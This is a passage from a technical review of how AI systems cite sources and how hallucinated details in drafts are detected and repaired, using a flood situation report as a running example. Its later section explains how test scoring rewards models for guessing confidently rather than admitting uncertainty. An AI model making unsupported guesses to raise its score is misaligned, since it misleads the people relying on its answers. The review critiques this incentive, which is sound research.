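First, the system may never search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found that the small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of requests and answered the rest in full without citations. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. Overviews on high-risk questions had no sources 17.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones, though the difference was smaller among short questions.

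The search can also miss the right document. If the fire service calls the campsite bridge "Mill Lane crossing", a search for "campsite bridge" may not find its update. The model could then write a faithful answer from worse evidence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) separates search failures from poor writing. If the search finds six of ten relevant updates and the model cites three of those six, the answer cites 30% of the relevant updates (60% × 50%). Better writing could raise this to 60% at most.

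A selected passage may be out of date or may change after the model uses it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) could confirm only 48% of claims in their climate category, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time they collected them. Many of the unconfirmed claims were probably right when Google produced them. A system that cites a forecast or road closure should save a dated copy of the page, because the link alone may lead to different information an hour later.

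The source itself can be false. If the system retrieves only the resident's post about the wrong bridge, it can cite the post correctly and still mislead the manager. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. A model could cite a page that contains another model's error, although detectors make mistakes and AI-written pages can be accurate.

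Sources sometimes conflict. In one overview, Google gave 2024 as the year of the film *Good Grief*, although one cited page listed 2023 and another 2024. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a medical system that sorts passages into supporting and refuting evidence and tracks which document each came from, but the system must then choose one answer from a fixed list. A situation report can instead include two conflicting death tolls and name the publisher of each.

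Even when a model has the right passage, it can rewrite an opinion as a fact. NotebookLM did this in the test by Hagar and colleagues, even though it cites its sources and had the lowest error rate. One check they recommend is whether the document argues the point or only mentions the topic.

A citation can also point to a real source that doesn't support the statement. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues found that none of the cited pages gave this instruction. The problem can be harder to spot when several AI agents work together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent that invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that were not in the official documentation it cited. The procedure was then passed on in vaguer language with the citation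 still attached.

The final check can also miss unsupported citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) used easy examples to set a checker to catch 90% of mismatched citations, but it caught only 37% of the harder ones that people had labelled unsupported.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited evidence. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a claim. *Wyvern* (2026), a paper on AI reports that combine text with other media, counts a citation as helpful if the cited evidence supports the claim and either the citation is enough by itself or the other citations are not enough without it.

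The invented report below has five claims and six citations.

| Claim | Cited evidence | Supported? | Helpful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river peaked at 3 a.m. | River gauge record | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| River Road is closed | County road log; article on flood insurance | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The school shelter is full | List showing 60 beds; register showing 60 people | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The campsite bridge has collapsed | Fire service update describing an intact deck | No | 0 of 1 |
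| Power will return by noon | None | No | None given |

Citation recall = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

Citation precision = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

The claim that the shelter is full needs both of its citations, because neither the number of beds nor the number of people is enough to show it alone. Citing the insurance article lowers precision but not recall, because the road log already supports the claim about the closure.

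Definitions vary between studies. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves uncited claims out of recall and measures them separately as coverage. In this example, coverage would be 80% and recall 75%. A system can therefore score well on recall by citing only its safest claims.

The way a test counts partial support also makes a large difference to the score. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that AI models gave to real biomedical papers and trial records, and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. *MAVIS* (2025), a test of answers to questions about images, gives half credit for partial support. The biomedical citations would score about 61% under that rule, and 84% if partial support counted in full.

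Neither measure would fall if the flood report omitted an evacuation order.

### How often sources support the claims

Recent measurements range from under half of claims to about nine in ten. Two more studies help explain the range. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared chatbots' claims with the citations directly after them.

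| Material | Share supported |
|---|---|
| 98,020 claims in Google AI Overviews on trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 89.0% |
| 4,876 claims in AI Overviews on factual questions (Webb) | 67% |
| 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews on health (Agnoli and colleagues) | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correcting for the checker's errors |
| Claims in chatbot web searches, against the attached citation (*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*) | 30% to 46% |

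The first three rows concern the same product. Even on health, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims, far more than Agnoli and colleagues did. The strictness of the checking program explains only part of this gap. When people checked 100 of the health statements by hand, they judged 67% supported, compared with the program's 54%.

The two studies also used different questions. Xu's team used popular searches, and only 74 of the resulting overviews were about health. The other study used long, detailed questions written to test medical chatbots.

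The studies also looked for support in different places. Xu's team counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. The chatbot study found that many claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by one that the chatbot had found but not cited. A test of only the attached link would count these claims as unsupported, and a reader who opened only that link would find no support either. Webb's test used only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page.

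The health figure leaves out uncited factual statements, which made up 20.8% of all statements. Counting them as unsupported would lower the share of supported statements to about 33%, or 40% after correction.

In Xu's study, 11% of claims were unsupported. Most of these were details that no checked source mentioned (7.0% of all claims). Sources contradicted another 2.7% of claims and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The researchers did not check social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%.

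### Citing a picture or a recording

A citation to a document can quote a sentence, and a simple program can confirm that the document contains it. A citation to a photograph can instead give the original file and a region, usually a rectangle around the relevant part, and a citation to a recording can give the file and a time span. A video citation also has to specify whether the evidence is in the picture or the sound, so Wan's team uses references such as "(audio, 0:42-0:46)".

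In the flood, the claim about the bridge could link to the original photograph, with the time it was taken and a rectangle around the deck, so the manager could check the claim in seconds. Citing the original recording is also safer than citing a transcript, which may have lost the "no" from "no chest pain". However, the original file doesn't prove that a picture is genuine, and a system could have correctly cited the fake photograph of Carlisle Bridge.

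Some claims can't be checked from one marked area of an image or a short clip. To check that nobody is on the bridge, the manager has to see all of it, and to check that a caller never mentioned chest pain, someone has to hear the entire call. A citation can also be too broad to help. An hour-long recording may well contain the evidence, but few people would listen to all of it. Even when a citation marks the right area of an image, the viewer has to decide whether a dark line is a crack or a shadow.

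Models often answer a question correctly but point to the wrong place in the document as evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging 41 pages and required them to draw boxes around their evidence. To identify the essential evidence, the researchers covered one element at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer.

| Model | Answer score | Score when the region must also be right |
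|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The table shows that an answer score is a poor measure of the evidence, although newer models now exist. About 70% of the essential evidence was text, so the test is less informative about photographs.

Citing video accurately seems to be harder. Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of questions correctly on one set of videos but scored 24.8 out of 100 for its citations. The citation score is rough because people checked citations for only ten of those videos. Wan's team also found that methods that forced models to cite more carefully often made their answers to complex questions less accurate.

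A model may draw a box around the correct part of a scan without having used that part to reach its answer. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced medical images with blank ones, and the accuracy of five models fell by only about a quarter. The models could answer many questions from the wording and general medical knowledge. A doctor could still check the finding inside the box, but couldn't tell from the box how the model reached its answer.

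### Retrieval in emergency triage

Retrieval can improve a decision as well as make it easier to check. The triage system that Wong and Wong tested had a lower harm score than nurses. It uses Hong Kong's triage guidelines and a database of 3,000 emergency visits. The system summarises the nurse's note, selects up to two guideline sections and finds similar cases among patients of the same age group and likely specialty. The model then makes three provisional recommendations, based on the patient's risk, the guidelines and the similar cases, and reconciles them into one triage level with an explanation.

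The researchers tested it on 236 patients who had visited one hospital in 2023. They compared it with the same model, DeepSeek-V3, without retrieval. Two senior nurses set the correct levels without seeing the original ones, and a third settled disagreements.

| Result | Model alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact triage level correct | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.801 | 0.902 |
| Overtriaged | 68 of 236 | 30 of 236 |
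| Undertriaged | 4 of 236 | 3 of 236 |
| Immediate patients recognised | 46 of 46 | 43 of 46 |

The last three rows use three groups (immediate, urgent and nonurgent) instead of all five levels. The system agreed with the final levels about as well as the two senior nurses agreed with each other (kappa 0.887).

The main benefit of retrieval was less overtriage. The model alone rated 86 patients as immediate, and the version with retrieval rated 56. But three of the patients moved to a lower category needed immediate care. The published figures imply that these were the only patients the version with retrieval undertriaged, while the model alone placed four urgent patients in the nonurgent group. At this hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and nonurgent patients about 240, so it's unclear which mistakes would do more harm. The numbers are also too small to show a real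 difference in undertriage.

Guidelines helped most with critical patients, while past cases helped most with the middle triage levels, where the rules leave more room for judgment. However, nobody had checked the triage levels in the case database, so the system could use an old mistake as a precedent. The "past" cases also came from 2024, the year after the test patients' visits. Wong and Wong chose this to test whether the system could handle data from different years, but a system in clinical use would have only earlier cases. The study was retrospective and affected no patient's care.

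### Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree

Doctors often compare a scan with other evidence and are cautious about drawing a conclusion when the two disagree. In *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026) try to make a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, do the same with chest X-rays. They give it three additional kinds of evidence: measurements of the image's brightness and texture, a summary of where another network focused, and medical terms from the radiologist's report. The model has to return an impression, its evidence, an uncertainty score, limitations and a safety note.

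| Evidence given to the model | Hallucinated keywords per study |
|---|---|
| Image only | 1.14 |
| Image, measurements and focus summary | 0.60 |
| Image and radiologist's report | 0.25 |
| All of these | 0.28 |

The paper attributes the improvement to agreement between sources, but its results suggest that the improvement came from the radiologist's report. Adding the other signals to the image and report made the result slightly worse. The report already contains the findings, so the model can largely repeat them. That wouldn't help with a scan that nobody has read yet.

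The method also doesn't separately test whether the pieces of evidence agree. It puts all the evidence into the prompt and leaves the model to reconcile it. The final check covers the format, the safety note and whether the model avoided a definite diagnosis. In a trial on 50 studies, the share of outputs that stated limitations fell from 100% to 80% when the model received the additional signals, and the share with safety notes fell by the same amount.

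A stricter design would have separate systems read the image and the other evidence without access to each other's conclusions, and would withhold the answer if those conclusions disagreed. The medical terms in Khan's method come from the same report that the model reads, so a match between them adds little support. Wong and Wong's three recommendations also come from one model, which could make the same mistake in all three.

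### Traceability and truth

A well-supported answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Agnoli's team graded the health overviews against criteria written by doctors, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%. One possible explanation is that the model writes from what it learned in training and then looks for pages to cite, but the team couldn't test this.

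Answers can become more accurate but less well supported. Webb compared Google's overviews on the same 158 questions before and after the move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Oumi makes the detector used in the test. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Neither objection clearly explains why support fell on the same questions.

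Grounding makes a claim traceable when the citation is right, but the claim may still be false. It protects only readers who open the source, and many don't. It also helps an organisation correct its mistakes. If the resident who posted about the bridge later names the correct bridge, the agency can find every sentence that relied on the post and warn the crews who received those sentences, as long as it keeps the references attached when someone copies a sentence into the next report.

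## Finding and repairing wrong details after drafting

The simplest way to repair a draft is self-correction, in which the model checks its own draft. In the flood example, the model would receive the photograph and its report, write a critique and revise the report. This takes no extra software, but the model processes the photograph again with the words "the bridge has collapsed" already in its input.

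### How a draft biases its own review

A critique is generated like any other text, so each word in it depends on the draft as well as the photograph. The word "collapsed" in the draft makes "collapsed" more probable in the critique, just as "tow rope" made "boat" more probable in a caption. The critique may therefore describe the error as correct, and the revised report will then repeat it.

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, measured this effect by asking two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, whether the objects they had named in a caption were really in the picture. When the models could also see the caption they had written up to that point, they said yes to hallucinated objects 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points more often than when they saw only the picture. Their answers about real objects changed by at most 2 points.

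However, hiding the draft leaves a bigger problem, because a model that mistakes a shadow for a boat once will often do so again. Even when they saw only the picture, the models confirmed 38% to 56% of their own hallucinations.

Asking a model separate questions about details in its draft can still catch a useful share of errors. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had a model answer questions such as "Is there a clock in the image?" about each object it had hallucinated. This lowered the model's CHAIR_s score from 49.0% to 36.0%.

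The model can also review the text in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A review in a new session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. A second review in the original session found 23% and raised more false alarms than the new-session review. Song first reported that the new session also beat a single review in the original session, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

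### Why revision can harm a good draft

Revision can also replace correct details with wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the net effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Here a is the share of answers that were right before revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

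Olmo-3.1-32B, one of the 29 open models in the study, fixed 20.7% of its wrong answers to yes-or-no reading questions and spoiled 1.4% of its right ones. About 86% of its original answers were right, so revision raised its accuracy by 1.7 points. At the same rates, revising a 40-claim situation report that was 99% correct would raise the average number of errors from 0.4 to about 0.9, because there are so many correct claims to spoil. If the model fixed errors at the same rate, revision would help only if it spoiled fewer than about one correct claim in 480. The rates for a real report could be quite different, but the more accurate the draft, the smaller the share of correct claims the model can spoil without adding errors overall.

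Across the whole study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. All five revision instructions that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and the neutrally worded one lowered it the least.

Self-correction works better when the model can easily check the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found improvements on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning and word games, with the most consistent gains on highly verifiable tasks. A model can check whether a report gives a date by reading the report, but to check what the report says about a bridge in a photograph, it has to interpret the photograph correctly.

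### How TIGER repairs a draft

Zhao and colleagues designed a method called TIGER to reduce the draft's influence and limit revision to the most doubtful claims. It works without retraining the model:

1. The model lists the facts in the input as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (bridge, is, intact). It does this once, before writing anything else.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. The model lists the draft's claims as triples, without seeing the input.
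4. A program compares each claim with the facts from the input and gives it a risk score.
5. The program selects the riskiest share of the claims, α. This was 20% for descriptions of pictures and sounds.
6. The model receives the input, the draft and the selected claims. It corrects claims that the input contradicts, keeps those that the input supports and removes those it can't verify.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat, up to five times for descriptions. The process stops early if no remaining claim has a risk of at least 0.3.

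In step 6, the model receives both the draft and the input, so some of the bias could return, but by then it also has a list of doubtful claims.

To calculate risk, the program turns each part of a triple into a list of numbers and measures how similar the corresponding parts of two triples are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the photograph yields (campsite bridge, appears, intact), the draft yields (bridge, is, collapsed), and the similarities are 0.90 for the subjects, 0.79 for the relations and 0.10 for the objects.

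Support, s, is the average of the three similarities for the best-matching fact:

s = (0.90 + 0.79 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.60

Conflict, c, is high when two triples have similar subjects and relations but different objects. The program uses the fact that conflicts most with the claim:

c = (0.90 + 0.79) / 2 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.76

Risk combines the two, with λ setting the weight of conflict. If λ is 1,

r = (1 − s) + λc = 0.40 + 0.76 = 1.16

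A well-supported claim, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.05, has a risk of only 0.10. In a 40-claim report, the program would select eight claims per round, almost certainly including the one about the bridge.

The example also shows why support alone isn't enough. The false claim gets a support score of 0.60 just because it is about the right bridge. In the tests on descriptions, λ was 0.5, which would give this claim a risk of 0.78.

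The risk score could miss a contradiction because programs of this kind often give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites. If the similarity between "intact" and "collapsed" were 0.60 instead of 0.10, the risk (with λ = 1) would fall from 1.16 to about 0.57. Counts such as "2" and "3" could cause the same problem. In a test of 96 questions about images, TIGER's answers improved in six of eight categories but got slightly worse on counting and on attributes such as colour. With only about a dozen questions per category, this could be chance.

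The program also passes support between claims about the same thing, keeping 70% of it at each step. This protects true details that the model missed when it listed the input's facts, but it can also protect invented ones. If the draft correctly states that the bridge crosses the river, with a support of 0.95, an invented crack in the same bridge gets a support of at least 0.67. Passing support still helped overall on photographs, where turning it off raised the hallucination rate from 5.0% to 6.3%.

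### The convergence bound

Zhao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected total risk after T rounds:

E[R_T] ≤ (1 − αε)^T × R_0 + (β + ξ) / (αε)

R_0 is the total risk of all the claims in the first draft. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The number of claims stays below a fixed limit.
- Each selected claim loses at least a share ε of its risk per round, on average.
- Repairs add at most β to the risk of the other claims per round, on average.
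- Mistakes in listing the new draft's claims add at most ξ per round, on average.

Suppose α is 0.2, ε is 0.5, β + ξ is 0.2 and the first draft has a total risk of 10. The first term shrinks by 10% per round and reaches 5.9 after five rounds. The second term stays at 2, so the upper limit on total risk is then 7.9. More rounds would bring this limit closer to 2 but never below it, because at a risk of 2, new mistakes can add as much risk per round as repairs remove.

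The theorem assumes that each repair makes progress, and it limits the measured risk, not the number of errors. For example, if the model misread the photograph in step 1 and listed (bridge, is, collapsed), that false claim would have a risk near zero, and the total risk could fall while the report stayed wrong.

More rounds of repair don't always reduce actual errors. In descriptions of sound recordings, the share of mentioned sounds without a match fell from 80.3% to 75.7% after five rounds, but was 78.6% when the researchers allowed seven.

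### Results on photographs

The table gives CHAIR_s, the sentence-level rate of naming absent objects, for COCO photographs.

| Model | No repair | Ordinary self-correction | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

TIGER had the lowest hallucination rate for every model. The evidence that self-correction amplifies hallucinations is weaker. Self-correction made Claude Haiku clearly worse, but it helped Gemini and made no difference to GPT-5.5. The increase for Qwen, the main model in the study, was only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs (0.008). Self-correction did make Qwen's descriptions less similar to human captions, with BERTScore falling from 0.588 to 0.528.

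Listing the facts separately undid this damage but didn't reduce hallucinations below the original rate. When Qwen received both lists as ordinary text, without risk scores, the rate returned to 0.070. It fell to 0.050 only when the ranking was added, so choosing which claims to repair seems to matter at least as much as keeping the draft away from the evidence.

They also looked for bias in the feedback itself. Using photographs from their test of objects that often appear together, they counted how often the feedback mentioned the missing object. The rate was 5.0% for ordinary self-correction and 2.0% for TIGER. The comparison is hard to interpret because a critique containing the correct statement "there is no boat" would also count as a mention, and TIGER's short list of claims gives it fewer chances to mention any object.

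### Results on disaster reports

The CrisisFACTS test resembles the flood case more closely. Zhao and colleagues chose one busy day from each of five disasters and gave Qwen each day's text streams and six images. They compared the resulting situation reports with the facts human assessors had listed.

| Disaster | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
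| Hurricane | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Wildfire | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Flood | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Explosion | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Tornado | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Precision here is the share of the report's facts that match the assessors' list, and recall is the share of the list that the report covers. On average, a 40-fact report would go from about 14 unmatched facts to fewer than two. Recall also rose, so TIGER did not improve precision just by deleting claims. But the repaired reports left out about a third of the listed facts.

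A match doesn't prove that a fact is true, because the assessors judged usefulness rather than truth. An unmatched fact may still be true. Some of the improvement came from making vague statements specific, as when TIGER changed "numerous road closures" to "a 9-mile stretch of Interstate 95 in Dillon County". The specific version is much more useful to a dispatcher if it's right, but more dangerous if it's wrong, because the dispatcher could send a crew there.

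Five days are too few to show how well the method would work in other disasters. The researchers also didn't report results for ordinary self-correction on these reports, so it's unclear how much of the gain required TIGER.

### The cost in time

TIGER raised the average time per photograph from 38.5 to 199.3 seconds on a single graphics processor, because it calls the model 12 times instead of once. Stopping after three rounds took 133 seconds and gave a hallucination rate of 0.055. Stopping when the risk no longer fell took 123 seconds and gave a rate of 0.060.

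A few minutes may be acceptable for a report that an agency issues every two hours, but not for a call about someone in the water. A full situation report could also take longer, since the hurricane example alone produced 387 facts from the input.

Checking objects while the model writes is faster than checking them afterward. Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, pauses the model when it names a new object and prompts it to check whether the object is in the picture. CLOSE combines the answer with signals from inside the model, then deletes the riskiest mentions and has the model continue with different words. With a target of rejecting 20% of mentions, CLOSE reduced hallucinated objects by 58% for LLaVA and 79% for Qwen3-VL, excluding scoring mistakes. The captions lost only about 3% of their real objects and took 7% to 18% longer to generate.

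Stricter settings cut LLaVA's hallucinated objects from 422 to 13 but also removed a third of the real ones. CLOSE also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. It checks only whether an object is present, so it would accept "bridge" whether or not the bridge had collapsed.

### Errors that TIGER can miss

TIGER's most serious weakness is that the same model reads the evidence and writes the draft. If it makes the same mistake both times, the two lists match and the program detects no risk. Wang and Lai's results suggest that shared mistakes are common.

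Zhao and colleagues tested TIGER with faulty lists of input facts, either deleting 30% of the facts or adding unrelated ones from other pictures. The hallucination rate rose only from 0.050 to 0.054 with deletions and 0.053 with additions. But these random changes are much less dangerous than a mistake shared by the fact list and the draft, because a fact from another picture is unlikely to match a false claim in the draft.

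Using a different program to read the picture could help. When the researchers replaced the model's list with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector, the hallucination rate was 0.055. The descriptions became less similar to human captions, probably because the detector's list contained no colours, positions or counts. The detector would have found the bridge but not described its condition. A second general-purpose model might do better, although two models trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes.

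When sources conflict, contradictory claims can get about the same risk. Suppose the input includes both the photograph of the intact bridge and the resident's post about a collapse. The post fully supports "the bridge has collapsed", but the photograph strongly conflicts with it. The reverse is true for "the bridge is intact". The program can flag the disagreement, but the model has to decide which source to rely on.

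Some claims also don't fit into triples. In a sample of outputs, one triple or several linked ones could express 87% of claims about COCO photographs, but only 74% of claims about sound recordings. The rest mostly involved time, causes, opinions or several things at once. "The road will reopen at noon if the water falls" would be hard to express this way. A model could also easily drop the attribution from a claim, shortening "a resident reports that the bridge has collapsed" to (bridge, is, collapsed).

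TIGER improved the average result even for captions with many such claims, but that comparison used only 33 captions, so the change from 9.1% to 6.1% could be due to a single caption.

TIGER also can't detect omissions, because it scores only what the draft contains. A similar program could run the comparison in reverse and list facts from the input that the draft left out, but someone would then have to decide which of several hundred missing facts matter.

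### Marking and editing the wrong words

In *ZINA*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues describe a method that marks the exact words that are wrong in an image description, labels the type of error and suggests a replacement. The six types are objects, attributes, numbers, visible text, relations and named entities. In one example, the method changes a train station's location in a description from Germany to Italy.

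ZINA uses two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, both trained further. The first finds suspicious words in a description, and an ordinary program marks them. The second checks whether each mark is right and proposes the correction. Because the program copies the text, the rest of the description stays unchanged. This is safer than asking a model to rewrite the whole text, which led GPT-4o to change "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine".

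For training and testing, 211 people marked errors in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models. The researchers also created 20,000 examples with planted errors, including errors that depend on each other. For example, a model that invents apples may then invent their location.

ZINA achieved an F1 score of 45.15 out of 100 for finding and classifying errors, compared with 29.37 for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that are correct. A version of ZINA that used one model to do everything scored 21.91, so dividing the work made a large difference. Wada and colleagues acknowledge that ZINA still often misses errors and is slow.

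The test was also easier than real use because ZINA received a detailed, human-written description of each image. GPT-4o scored 27.02 without the image, only about two points less than with it, so it probably relied mostly on comparing the AI's text with that description. An emergency manager who already had a reliable description of the bridge wouldn't need the AI report. TIGER doesn't require a human-written description, which makes it more practical for new photographs. ZINA's marks would still be useful to an editor, since they show which words to check.

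### Disagreement among repeated answers

A system can also look for errors by asking the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known versions of this idea, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates

SE = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. If six of ten answers describe the bridge as intact and four as collapsed, the entropy is about 0.67. If all ten describe it as collapsed, the entropy is 0, and the system treats the false answer as reliable.

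In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions, collecting ten answers to most questions and grouping them by meaning. Among the questions that led to hallucinations, the share with all answers in a single group ranged from 39% to 99% across the sets. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy detected hallucinations no better than chance on four of the seven sets, including one about reading handwritten cheques.

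Some of this agreement may come from the way the program grouped the answers. A measure that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups had an AUC of 0.774 on the cheques, compared with 0.500 for standard semantic entropy, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping ignored. A program that treats $1,400 and $1,490 as the same answer would miss the kind of error that matters on a cheque or in a casualty count.

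Better grouping won't help when the answers are identical. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of its hallucinations, a small Llama model gave the same answer word for word in all ten attempts.

To check one claim in a report, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) generates 25 new texts from the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. It then calculates the entropy across the three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 texts support the claim or all contradict it, so a system that used only this number would treat the two cases alike. It should also record which way the texts agree.

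The probabilities that a model assigns to its words can reveal some errors that it repeats. Pawar and colleagues combined these probabilities across the repeated answers and got an AUC of 0.812 on the cheques with GPT-5.4. But when all the answers fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers looked more certain than the typical correct answer. A model could therefore assign high probabilities to ten wrong readings of the bridge photograph, so a second photograph from another angle would be a better check than another reading.

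## Withholding or flagging uncertain claims

If nobody can get a second photograph of the bridge in time, the system can still avoid misleading the manager by not stating whether the bridge is standing. Models often guess instead, which Kalai and colleagues blame partly on how developers score them.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know".

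Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first replies "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, but makes 36 false statements. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and his co-authors examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade written answers, and that model may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Giving the tested model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still earns a higher score on average when the search finds nothing useful.

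They propose choosing a confidence level, t, and scoring answers as follows:

- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: a loss of t / (1 − t) points

A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If t is 0.9, it loses 9 points. With that penalty, the model that guessed would score 64 − 36 × 9 = −260, and the cautious one would still score 60.

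The paper also recommends stating t in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. Testers could then check whether it becomes more cautious as t rises. The rule would have to apply to the main tests that developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have too little influence.

This argument about incentives is not experimental evidence that a different scoring rule produces more honest models. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows how rewarding accuracy can conflict with discouraging hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model got 50% of questions right on a test of factual knowledge, five percentage points less than an earlier Google model, but had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models. A ranking by accuracy alone would have placed it below the earlier model.

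### What AA-Omniscience measures

That test was AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed for the testing company Artificial Analysis. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between versions.

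The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. This is the rule above with t set at 0.5. The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 51% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. For GPT-6 Astra, this is 51% × 37%, or about 19%.

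| Model and test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score | Score if t = 0.75 | Score if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (v1) | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42 | 28 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (v1) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 | 6 | −107 |

The last two columns are approximate because they apply the stricter penalties to the rounded results. Claude's rates also come from its accuracy and net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists both as the highest of any model.

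At t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, all three models would score lower than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. The questions are deliberately hard, and the models might decline more often if the prompt stated this penalty. Still, these results give little reason to rely on a model's unaided recall when answers must be right nine times in ten.

On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so each gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the older version, which suggests the figure depends a lot on the questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

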